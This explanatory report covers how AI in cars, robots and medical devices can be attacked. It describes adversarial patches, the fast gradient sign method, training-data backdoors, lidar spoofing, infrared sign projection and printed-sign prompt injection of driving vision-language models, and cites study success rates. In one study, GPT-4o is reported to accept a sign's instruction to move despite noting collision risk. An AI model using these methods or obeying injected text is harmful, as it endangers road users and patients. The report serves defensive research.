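# Security of AI in safety-critical parts of vehicles, machinery and medical devices

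## How can a security failure in an AI component injure someone?

A safety component is a part of a product that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Car brakes and the emergency stop on a factory press are safety components. Manufacturers now also build safety components around trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules an engineer wrote. European law defines the term more narrowly, but this section uses the engineering sense.

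Automatic emergency braking is a typical case in cars. A camera, often together with a radar, monitors the road ahead. A neural network, a model with a very large number of adjustable parameters, detects pedestrians and vehicles, and the car brakes if a collision is close. In a robot cell, the part of a factory floor where an industrial arm works, a camera system can detect a person walking in and stop the arm. An insulin pump can use a model that predicts blood sugar and sets the dose. CT scanner software can flag a suspected brain bleed so that a radiologist reads that scan first. The pump acts on the body directly, while the scanner software acts through a doctor, so a bleed it misses harms the patient by delaying treatment.

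A compromised AI component can injure someone by acting when it should not, for example by braking a car hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. It can also injure someone by failing to act when it should. This kind of failure is harder to notice because many safety functions are idle most of the time. Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026) describes this problem in chemical plants, where separate controllers shut a process down if it leaves its safe range. A cybersecurity weakness can stop that shutdown from working when it is needed.

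### Accidents and adversaries

Safety engineering developed around accidents. Safety engineers look for hazards, which are system states that can lead to injury or damage. Functional safety is the discipline of making sure that control systems do not cause harm when parts of them fail. Security engineering starts from people who want something to go wrong. In *此安全非彼安全*, an essay on the Chinese word that covers both ideas, Zhao (2026) relays the distinction that safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system.

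Safety engineers also collect different evidence from security engineers. They look for failure rates and a list of hazards with a countermeasure for each, while security engineers look at who might attack, by what route, and whether the controls block that route. A car can do very well on the safety engineer's list and still have an update server that is easy to break into.

In a machine that moves or delivers doses, a security failure can become a safety failure. Zhao's examples include a cyberattack that disables a train's brakes and one that makes a medical device give the wrong dose. Safety features can also weaken security. Remote diagnostic ports and emergency maintenance passwords are there for safety, but both give an intruder a way in. Menon and Vidalis quote the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". This is right, but security doesn't guarantee safety, since a perfectly secure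 car can still fail to brake for a pedestrian in fog.

### From a strip of tape to a collision

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides an autonomous system into four connected parts: a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the dynamics (the resulting physical motion). For a manipulated input to injure someone, its effects must carry through all four. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of stray road markings that send a driverless car towards oncoming traffic.

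Suppose an attacker sticks tape to the road at a slight slant to the left. The camera accurately records the road and the tape. The perception network, which was trained on pictures of ordinary roads, misclassifies the tape as the edge of the lane, so its estimate of the lane's centre moves left by half a metre every second. The controller has no other information about the lane, so it steers to follow that estimate, as designed. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after about 1.7 seconds. At 72 kilometres an hour, it travels 34 metres in that time. If another car is coming, the people in both may die.

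Nothing in the car broke. A mechanic who checked the camera, the computer and the steering afterwards would find all of them in order.

Engineers can interrupt this sequence at each step. At the sensor, they can check the camera against radar or a stored map of the road. At the network, developers can train the model on manipulated pictures so that it resists them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that this training usually reduces accuracy on clean pictures. It also reports that researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs and, in separate work, thirteen published defences. Hardening the network therefore helps, but engineers should not rely on it alone.

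A conventional program at the controller can refuse any command outside fixed limits. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, base their approach on such guards. They surround the learned part with simpler parts that engineers can understand almost completely, so that engineers have to trust the learned part as little as possible. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies give similar advice for plants in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend safe operating bounds, human approval of critical actions and a way to return to control without AI. They also caution that where AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before an operator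 notices it.

Physical measures are the last chance to reduce an injury. A lower speed, a fence around the robot or a mechanical limit on how much a pump can deliver in an hour will do this even if all the software has gone wrong.

### Where an attacker can get in

Tape on a road is an adversarial attack: someone alters an input on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The attacker does not have to find the right alteration by luck. An image network is one long formula, and anyone with a copy can calculate, pixel by pixel, whether a slightly brighter or darker value increases the network's error. An early recipe, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel at once:

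x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label and L is the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to change each pixel to raise that error, and ε is a step small enough that a person may not notice the change. An attack on a real object also has to work from different angles and in different light, so the attacker optimises it over many simulated views at once.

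An attacker without a copy of the model can send it inputs and adjust them according to its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that in recent work this typically takes fewer than 1,000 tries. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, developing the input on a substitute model and then trying it on the target. This works surprisingly often because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between their categories.

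Language models and vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text or images in its input as instructions. This can happen because the model receives the developer's instructions and outside material together, so a printed sign in view of a camera could carry a command. CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The reason they give is unreliability, particularly invented output, so the advice would apply even without attacks.

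Some attacks begin long before the product is in use. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In a backdoor attack, for instance, someone adds a small white square to some training pictures and makes the model learn a wrong label for them. The trained model performs normally until it sees a white square, so an acceptance test will miss the backdoor unless the testers happen to include the square. The stored model is a file of numbers, and anyone who can write to that file can change the model's behaviour directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning.

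An attacker can cause an injury through a software update with hardly any knowledge of AI. In Zhao's example, an attacker gets around the check on an update's digital signature and installs a version that changes one perception threshold. Suppose the car brakes for anything that the network rates as a pedestrian with more than 50 per cent confidence, and the attacker raises that figure to 99. If the network identifies a woman on a crossing with 90 per cent confidence, the car no longer brakes for her. The safety case, the structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, was based on the old threshold, so it no longer applies.

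Attackers can also reach an AI component through its network connection or its suppliers. Some industrial devices with built-in AI need the internet to function, and CISA warns that intruders can use each new remote path too. It recommends sending data out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system standing access to the inside. Many companies adapt a model that somebody else trained, and a malicious function inserted in the original model ends up in every product built on it. CISA tells plant operators to ask vendors for a list of software components and where the models are hosted. Such a list helps to trace a bad component once someone has found it, but it will not reveal a backdoor.

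### The arithmetic of two channels and of a fleet

Much of safety engineering rests on redundancy. Take two channels that detect obstacles, each of which fails on 1 occasion in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or 1 time in 100 million. The general rule, however, is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and everything depends on the last factor. If channel B fails in only one of every hundred cases in which A has failed, the pair fails once in a million occasions, a hundred times more often than the simple multiplication promises. If a single attack defeats both channels, the last factor is 1 and the second channel has added nothing.

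Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can feasibly validate the independence that the small joint failure rate requires. By a rough calculation, testers would need about 300 million occasions without a joint failure to demonstrate a rate below 1 in 100 million with 95 per cent confidence. The independence assumption can fail even without an attacker. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

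An attacker also invalidates the first factor, the 1 in 10,000 rate at which ordinary traffic produces an input that makes channel A fail. Someone who has found such an input can present it repeatedly, so that rate no longer applies to the car under attack.

What the two channels have in common therefore matters more than their number. Two neural networks behind the same camera offer little protection, because an input that fools one may well fool the other. A camera and a radar offer more, since tape on asphalt barely changes a radar echo. But if the same maintenance laptop can reconfigure both, the attacker needs only that laptop. Menon and Vidalis point out that, in redundant systems generally, a breach may switch off the secondary system.

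The same reasoning applies across a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby put the target for dangerous failures in a car at about 1 in 10 million per hour. For 100,000 cars in use at the same time that gives

100,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.01 failures an hour

or one every hundred hours somewhere in the fleet. Such failures come singly, and the manufacturer has time to investigate and recall. The cars all run the same software, though. If a malicious update disables braking in all of them, the fleet suffers in one hour as many failures as chance would spread over 10 million hours, which is more than 1,100 years.

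That is the worst case. Tape on a road can affect only the cars that pass it, and a manufacturer that releases updates in stages can stop a bad one early. Still, a failure rate per vehicle does not show how many vehicles could fail together.

### Nothing complete to check against

An engineer who programs a pressure valve can write down the whole requirement, which is to open above 8 bar, and a tester can check the valve against it. No one has written an equivalent requirement for recognising a pedestrian. People in wheelchairs, people behind umbrellas and children in costumes all count, and no rule about pixel values covers them. Developers use training pictures in place of a specification, and these show only a sample of what pedestrians can look like.

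A grey image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Tests cover a tiny fraction of these, usually images that resemble normal driving. The results are a tolerable guide to how the car will perform in normal driving but a poor guide to its security, because attackers search for failures among the untested images.

Verification tools can prove, for some networks, that no change below a certain size will alter the answer for a given picture. Vassilev and colleagues note that these tools still need a lot of computation and scale badly, and a proof that small changes won't alter an answer does not establish that the answer was right. Another approach is to write a contract, a condition that the network's output must meet for the whole system to stay safe. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural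 Perception* notes that this method cannot quantify the system's safety once the network breaks the contract, which is what an attacker is trying to make it do. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of every critical part, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

### Ordinary malfunction

A fair objection is that the familiar injuries from automated vehicles did not involve an attacker. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss two of the best-known cases. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, after its software had repeatedly changed its classification of her. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled over to the kerb with her underneath. Much current research also concerns unintended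 failures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, examines weather, lighting and geography as causes of dangerous misperception.

The record of attacks also supports the objection. The swerving cars and misread stop signs that Vassilev and colleagues mention come from researchers' experiments. Their prominent real-world examples of evasion involve face recognition, phishing detection and malware. The identity-checking company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, many of them by people trying to claim unemployment benefits. Those who used masks and wigs did not need to compute a model's gradients. Criminals do attack trained models when there is money in it, and they prefer simple methods, but making a stranger's car swerve has no obvious financial reward.

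This gives a manufacturer with a limited budget good reason to fix misperception in rain before misperception of tape. It is a weaker reason to expect that attacks will stay rare. Accident statistics can help predict next year's accidents in rain, but they are little help in predicting what a hostile state or an extortionist will decide to do. Given the number of vehicles in a fleet, the first successful attack could also be a large one. Engineers haven't looked very hard for weaknesses either. According to Processing Magazine, hazard studies of process plants rarely cover cybersecurity weaknesses, although the relevant international standard has required security risk assessments of the plants' safety systems since 2016.

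A count of known attacks also leaves out any that investigators mistook for accidents. If someone puts tape on a road to make a car steer out of its lane, they can peel it off in a minute, leaving no visible cause. Without the camera image from that moment, an investigator would have a hard time telling sabotage from an accident. CISA advises plant operators to log the inputs and outputs of their AI components, partly for forensic purposes.

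## Can an attacker fool the perception of a car on sale today?

Yes, but so far researchers have fooled only some functions of some cars. They have hidden a stop sign from one production car and made cars from two leading brands detect signs that did not exist. They have also made a self-driving research vehicle hit an inflatable car. But many attacks that work well on a neural network in a laboratory had no effect on production cars.

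Most of the tests on production cars concern traffic sign recognition. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, a neural network finds the signs, and the car shows the speed limit or a stop sign on its dashboard. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US offer this. In many cars the driver decides how to respond to the sign, so a missing icon does little harm if they are watching the road. A missed sign matters more in cars that react to signs by themselves, as some Teslas do.

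### How signs, light and mirrors mislead sensors

In each of these attacks, the attacker changes something in the car's surroundings, and the car processes it as it would anything else. The attacker doesn't need to break into the car's computers.

In a hiding attack, an attacker covers part or all of a real sign with a printed pattern to stop the network from detecting it. In a faking attack, which researchers call an appearing attack, the attacker uses a pattern that the network detects as a sign but people see as something else. The pattern can also be made of light. Many camera sensors register near-infrared light, which people can't see, so a sign can look normal to the driver while the camera records something different.

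A lidar sensor measures distance by firing a laser pulse and timing the echo. Light that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Many such measurements make up a cloud of points, in which software looks for cars and people. In lidar spoofing, an attacker shines a stronger laser into the sensor, and the false echoes overwrite the real ones. A false echo after 100 billionths of a second puts a point 15 metres away, where there may be nothing. With enough of these points, the software detects a wall. If the attacker overwrites the echoes from a pedestrian instead, the pedestrian disappears from the cloud.

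A mirror can have similar effects without any electronics. The lidar's software assumes that light travels out and back in a straight line, so a beam that bounces off a mirror produces a point in the wrong place. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), flat mirrors added false objects to lidar data and removed real ones. The mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and triggered dangerous driving. The researchers used a simulator to try different arrangements of mirrors safely.

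### Four cars on a car park roof

Before 2024 there was very little evidence about production cars. Six earlier projects had built working physical attacks on sign recognition, but only two had tried an attack on a commercial car, and each of those used a single model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented models. They say only that the four are among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous, because it counts every car from all five brands, as if each brand used the same system in all its models.

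The team tested hiding attacks on two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. They rebuilt the three published attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar networks. The cars' software is secret, so these were transfer attacks, each developed on two freely available networks. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were five functions to attack and 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations of function, attack and network. On sunny afternoons, the team drove each car towards each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

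The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against unfamiliar networks.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Car keeps a detected sign in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
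| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful attacks were developed on different networks, and both fooled car 2's recognition of stop signs. Laboratory figures were a poor guide to how the attacks performed on the cars. One of the successful attacks fooled car 2 every time, although its original paper reported a success rate of only 18.9 per cent against unfamiliar networks. The attack with the best published figure, 89.8 per cent, fooled none of the four cars, although its inventors had reported success on a commercial car of their own.

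Errors in rebuilding the attacks probably do not explain the failures. In the original papers' set-ups, two of the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published versions and the third did better. But each combination was run only three times, and an attack that works 60 per cent of the time would fail all three runs about one time in sixteen. Wang and colleagues explain that three runs took over two hours per car, and that thirty would have taken at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely. Their result is good evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general, but weaker evidence about any single entry in the table.

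### Why a fake sign succeeds more easily than a hidden one

To find out why, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds and took the sign away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as though the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one picture to the next, typically keeps an object for at most three seconds. These cars stored the sign's type and position until they had passed that position, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The design is sensible because a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it.

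This memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose that during the approach there are n moments at which the car could detect a sign and store it, and that the attack works at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work at every moment, because a single correct detection is enough for the car to store the sign:

P(hiding succeeds) = pⁿ

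To fake a sign, the attack has to work only once. It fails only if it fails at every moment, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(faking succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, hiding succeeds in 3.1 per cent of approaches and faking in 96.9 per cent. In a test on single pictures, both attacks would have scored 50 per cent. Even with p = 0.9, hiding succeeds in only 59 per cent of approaches.

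Because p depends on distance, the full formula multiplies together a separate success rate for each stretch of road. One weak stretch can therefore sharply reduce a hiding attack's overall success rate. One of the three attacks hid a stop sign from the network it was designed against 100 per cent of the time at 25 to 30 metres, but only 10 per cent of the time at 5 to 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8 per cent, which fell to 6.6 per cent when the calculation included memory. The other two fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent and from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent. These three attacks had full access to the network. For transfer attacks on six other networks, the average fell from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent, which is much closer to what happened on the car park roof.

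Memory can't be the whole explanation. Car 1 has no such memory for stop signs and still resisted all six attacks, while car 2 has it and was the only car to be fooled. The manufacturers' networks may differ too much from the public ones on which the team developed the attacks, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

### What the independence assumption leaves out

The formulas assume that the five moments are independent, but the moments share the same printed pattern, afternoon light and network. An attack that works at 20 metres will therefore probably work at 18.

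In the extreme case, the attack works at all five moments or at none. Hiding and faking then both succeed 50 per cent of the time, and the memory makes no difference. Real attacks should lie between this case and full independence, with hiding succeeding 3.1 to 50 per cent of the time and faking 50 to 96.9 per cent. Even without independence, faking is always at least as easy as hiding for the same pattern of hits and misses, because an attack that works at every moment also works at least once.

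In the car park tests, each combination either succeeded all three times or failed all three times. With p = 0.5 and five independent moments, the chance of hiding a stop sign three times in a row is about 1 in 33,000, yet two different attacks did so. Against car 2, therefore, either p was close to 1 or the moments succeeded or failed together.

Speed also matters, because it determines n. If a car needs one second to store a sign, it has about 13 chances to do so in the last 30 metres at 5 mph, and about two at 35 mph. With p = 0.5, the formula puts a hiding attack's chance of success at 1 in 11,000 at 5 mph and about 27 per cent at 35 mph. The real difference is surely smaller, because moments closer together are more alike. Still, a slow drive across a car park is a hard test for a hiding attack, and the 6.67 per cent may understate how often one would succeed on a road.

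### Fake signs on production cars

If the reasoning about memory is right, faking attacks should do much better on production cars than hiding attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on the study of four cars, tested a faking attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make a picture that looks like a logo or graffiti but that a network classifies as a particular traffic sign. It succeeded 97 per cent of the time against the sign recognition of cars from two leading brands, in tests with two types of sign in different positions.

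This is what the formula predicts, but the comparison is not controlled. DiffSign is newer than the three attacks that failed on the car park roof, and it transfers unusually well between networks. In the team's broader physical tests, across distances, angles and lighting, it averaged 83.3 per cent.

Anyone can fool a car with a forged stop sign, but it would fool human drivers too. The advantage of a disguised pattern is that people have no reason to report it. It could be on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, so the attacker would not have to touch a real sign. Ma and colleagues give the example of a pattern that a car on a motorway reads as a 5 km/h limit. They also used a simulation platform called PASS to measure how a fake stop sign would affect a complete driving system. The fake sign caused a needless emergency stop every time, while the older attacks never did. The simulation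 does not show whether the two production cars would have braked, because that depends on what each manufacturer lets the sign reader control.

### A pattern in infrared light

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented in 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues used light instead of print. They shone an infrared torch through a patterned film to project the pattern onto a sign. The equipment cost less than US$50 and took well under a minute to set up. The attack could make a network mistake a sign for one the attacker chose, for example a stop sign for a speed limit, whereas earlier infrared attacks could only make it misread signs unpredictably.

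With a stationary camera indoors, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time in all five of the team's scenarios, which included hiding a sign altogether. Outdoors, it succeeded 80 to 100 per cent of the time. When the team drove past the sign, the attack worked in 79.8 to 99.4 per cent of individual video frames at 10 km/h and in 84.4 to 98 per cent at 30 km/h.

These figures look far worse for the car than the 6.67 per cent from the car park, but none of them came from a manufacturer's system. Zimmer and colleagues attacked research networks they had trained on public collections of German, American and other signs. Most of the physical tests used a cheap Raspberry Pi hobbyist camera without an infrared filter. In indoor tests with a type of camera used in automated driving, 90 per cent of their patterns worked. They argue that many cars' cameras also lack the filter because it makes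 them worse at night. They informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla of their results.

Daylight is a more serious limit. The physical tests were done at about 1,000 lux, roughly the light on a heavily overcast day, and the strongest torch worked in up to 1,100 lux. In the team's computer simulation, the success rate for making a speed limit look like the lowest one fell from 96 per cent in near darkness to under 5 per cent at 5,000 lux. Wang's team measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on their sunny car park roof. An attack with this equipment would therefore need dusk, deep shade or bad weather.

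Hiding a sign in a high share of frames is also less effective than it seems if the car remembers the signs it has detected. At 30 km/h the infrared pattern hid the sign in 85.7 per cent of frames. If that were the chance of hiding it at each of five independent moments, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach only 46 per cent of the time. The result of an attack that swaps one sign for another depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory, and Wang and colleagues leave that question open.

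The infrared team also tested defences. Training on manipulated pictures reduced the attack's success in digital tests from 95 to 63 per cent. A detector that counts the separate shapes on a sign did better, because the projected pattern adds many. It missed about 2 per cent of attacks on a stationary camera but 25 per cent on a moving one, because distant signs are small and their shapes are hard to separate.

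### Lidar at 60 kilometres an hour

Lidar matters most for robotaxis, which rely heavily on it. Until recently, researchers had spoofed lidar only on targets that were stationary or moving at 5 km/h at most, and from no more than 15 metres away. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a lidar by the light it emits and keeps a laser pointed at it from 110 metres away. A person then drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards the device at up to 60 km/h, while a pedestrian stood near the road.

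At 60 km/h, the attack made the detection software miss the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The team gives the braking distance at that speed as 20 metres, excluding reaction time. Half a second of reaction time adds 8 metres, so a car that first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres cannot stop in time.

Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting, which marks their pulses so that they can reject those from other sensors. The ordinary attack had little effect on two models with this feature, so the team developed another version. At 60 km/h, the new version succeeded 100 per cent of the time when the car was more than 40 metres from the pedestrian. Between 20 and 30 metres, the range that matters most for braking, it made no measurable difference. The software missed the pedestrian 50 per cent of the time with the attack and 51 per cent of the time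 without it.

A missed detection does not always cause a crash, and a human was driving in these runs. Sato and colleagues tested the full sequence, from the attack to the vehicle's response, on a small research vehicle that drove itself with Autoware. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, a false wall made the vehicle stop and kept it stationary for as long as the attack lasted.

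Sato's team considers a crash at higher speed very likely to be feasible, but the 60 km/h runs used a different sensor and different detection software from the vehicle that crashed. Robotaxi companies may also have defences that outsiders do not know about. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of automated vehicles, sets out the conditions that must hold for a vanished object to lead to a collision. For example, the attacker has to keep the attack going almost without a break, and the lidar has to outweigh the other sensors when the car combines them. A camera or radar that still detects the pedestrian can prevent the crash if the software gives it enough weight. Sato's team doubts that this is a sufficient defence today, because the most highly automated vehicles depend so much on lidar.

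Some vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to the previous one or to a map. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed in *D-SLAMSpoof* that false returns can shift this estimate even in cities and buildings, where many walls and corners normally keep it accurate. If the estimate is a metre too far left, the car will steer right to compensate. Their defence compares the lidar's estimate with measurements of acceleration and turning from motion sensors inside the vehicle, which a roadside laser cannot affect. It detected the attacks accurately and kept the position error small.

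### Signs that give instructions

Some developers want vision-language models to help with driving because these models can interpret scenes missing from the training data, such as an unusual accident or a police officer directing traffic. To do that, the models have to use written words, which leaves them open to prompt injection from a printed sign.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for the words and colours most likely to make a sign produce the action an attacker wants. The researchers tested the resulting signs on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera pictures before choosing an action. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and street pictures not used in the search, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action 82 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent without a sign. With InternVL, a smaller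 open model, the figure was 51 per cent, but InternVL chose the same action 33 per cent of the time without a sign, so part of the 51 per cent was due to poor driving rather than the attack.

The team also printed the signs and tried them on a small robot car with another robot in its path, where the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o wrongly decided to go 4 per cent of the time without a sign, 88 per cent with a sign on the other robot and 92.5 per cent with one beside it. InternVL's error rate was 17 per cent without a sign, 54 per cent with a sign on the other robot and 42 per cent with one beside it. In one case GPT-4o wrote that the car could collide with something if it moved forward, and then gave the sign as a reason to think that moving was safe.

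A passer-by might read one of these signs and report it, but an attacker could make that less likely by using a language few people nearby can read. Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked.

Making the model ignore all text is not a workable defence, because it would then ignore road signs too. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives two examples using edited street pictures. When told to drive ahead, an unprotected model instead followed a billboard's instruction to turn right. When told to drive forward past a "Road Closed" sign, it ignored the sign and carried on. The researchers' own system, which judges whether a text is relevant before acting on it, got both cases right. Burbano and colleagues also reject a rule that only authenticated instructions count, because a worker holding up a sign at roadworks has no way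 to authenticate it. They conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation, and nobody yet knows how to make a model do that reliably.

None of these experiments used a production car. They point to a risk in a design that some manufacturers may adopt. A car that reads signs only with a dedicated network does not act on a sentence written on a billboard.

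### From a network's score to a car's behaviour

A high success rate against a network proves that the network has a weakness, which its developer should take seriously. It does not give the probability that a car will be fooled. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70 per cent of the time but had no effect on the full driving system, which also included tracking, planning and control. Published rates can also understate the risk to a car, since an attack with a published transfer rate of 18.9 per cent fooled car 2 every time.

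Single-frame scores can even rank two attacks in the wrong order, which could lead researchers to defend against the less effective one. One project whose work Wang and colleagues rebuilt had produced both a hiding attack and a faking attack. The hiding attack was about three times as successful as the faking attack on single frames, with full access to the network. Over a whole approach by a car with a memory, the estimated success rates were 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for faking.

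How much the rest of the car protects against a fooled network depends on the function. Sign recognition often just displays an icon, and the driver can overrule it. Lane keeping steers the car directly, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* also cites work in which patches on the road surface made a car leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. The network's score is therefore a better guide to the danger for functions like lane keeping than for sign recognition.

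Manufacturers can make faking a sign harder by having the car wait for more detections before it stores the sign, but this makes hiding a sign easier. With five independent moments and p = 0.5 again, hiding succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time and faking 96.9 per cent if the car stores a sign after one detection. If it waits for two detections, hiding succeeds 18.8 per cent of the time and faking 81.3 per cent. If it waits for three, both succeed 50 per cent of the time. To reduce both at once, the manufacturer has to make the network harder to fool or add a source of information that a printed pattern cannot change, such as a map. Of the 13 brands known to offer sign recognition, 12 mention only the camera on their websites and in their manuals.

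## How do attackers get into connected products, and how much does AI help them?

Attackers mostly get into connected products through ordinary weaknesses, such as a password that nobody changed or a web service that anyone can query. AI has so far given them few new methods, but it lets them search far more systems for the old weaknesses with much less effort. Vehicles, machines and medical devices that stay in use for 10 to 20 years are affected most, because their makers fix flaws slowly.

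An attacker who fools a camera with a printed pattern has to put the pattern where a car will pass it. An attacker who breaks in remotely can work from another country and may reach every car that uses the same online service.

### From a phone app to the brakes

A connected car contains a telematics unit, a small computer that exchanges data with the manufacturer's servers over the mobile network. When the owner taps "unlock" in the phone app, the app sends a request to a server. The server checks that the account is linked to that car and forwards the command to the telematics unit, which puts a message on the car's internal network. The computer that controls the doors then unlocks them.

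An attacker who steals a car owner's app password can do whatever the app allows, such as locating or unlocking the car, without hacking the car itself. If the server doesn't properly check which account belongs to which car, the attacker can do the same to other people's cars.

Apps don't normally offer steering or braking, so an attacker who wants to control those has to take over a computer in the car through a flaw in its software. This is usually the telematics unit or the infotainment system (the screen, radio and navigation). In many cars, the attacker must then get past a gateway, which restricts what can cross from the connected part of the network to the part with the brakes and steering. Finally, they must send messages that the brake or steering computer accepts.

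In 2015, security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering, brakes and accelerator through its infotainment system. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

An update server can offer attackers a shorter route into the car. Manufacturers use these servers to replace the car's software, including the driving software in some models, so the gateway has to let updates through. The main protection is a digital signature, which the car checks before installing an update. An intruder who controls the server should not be able to get into the cars without also forging the signature, but one who can forge it can change every car that installs the update.

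Intruders can also do harm without reaching the car. A single mistake in one cloud service left data from about 800,000 electric cars across four brands (Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda) open to anyone on the internet for several months. The data included precise locations and the owners' home addresses, according to *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026). The leak, which gave nobody control of a car, became public in December 2024 after ethical hackers found it through a whistleblower's tip.

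### Where the reported flaws are

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology presented a study of 413 flaws in automotive software, taken from US National Vulnerability Database records for January 2022 to September 2024. Software outside the car, such as apps and web services, accounted for 36.2 per cent of the flaws, chips and embedded software for 23.5 per cent, and telematics for 14.8 per cent. The share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the previous decade.

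An earlier study of the same database, *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025), shows how this happened. Basu and Staron searched the records from 2018 to September 2024 for car brand names and similar terms. They removed false matches by hand, such as flaws whose descriptions used "vehicle" only figuratively. This left 1,663 flaws, which they assigned to parts of the connected-car system. The two studies selected their records differently, so their counts don't match.

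| Where the flaw was | 2018–2021 | January 2022–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and embedded software | 903 | 118 |
| External applications | 64 | 168 |
| Manufacturers' development and support software | 58 | 97 |
| Telematics | 51 | 64 |
| Control units for functions such as braking | 18 | 41 |
| Infotainment, sensors and communication links | 36 | 42 |

External applications rose from 6 to 32 per cent of reported flaws, and chips fell from 80 to 22 per cent. The share for external applications rose partly because there were so few reports about chips. It would have reached 15 per cent even if the number of flaws in external applications had stayed at 64. But that number also grew, from 16 a year to about 61.

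The types of flaw changed too. Basu and Staron counted 10 cases of SQL injection in the first period and 77 in the second. In this attack, someone types database commands into a field meant for something like a name, and a badly written website runs them. Web developers have known how to prevent it for more than twenty years. Srijita Basu, who worked on both studies, told gHale that the team was surprised by how basic some of the weaknesses were.

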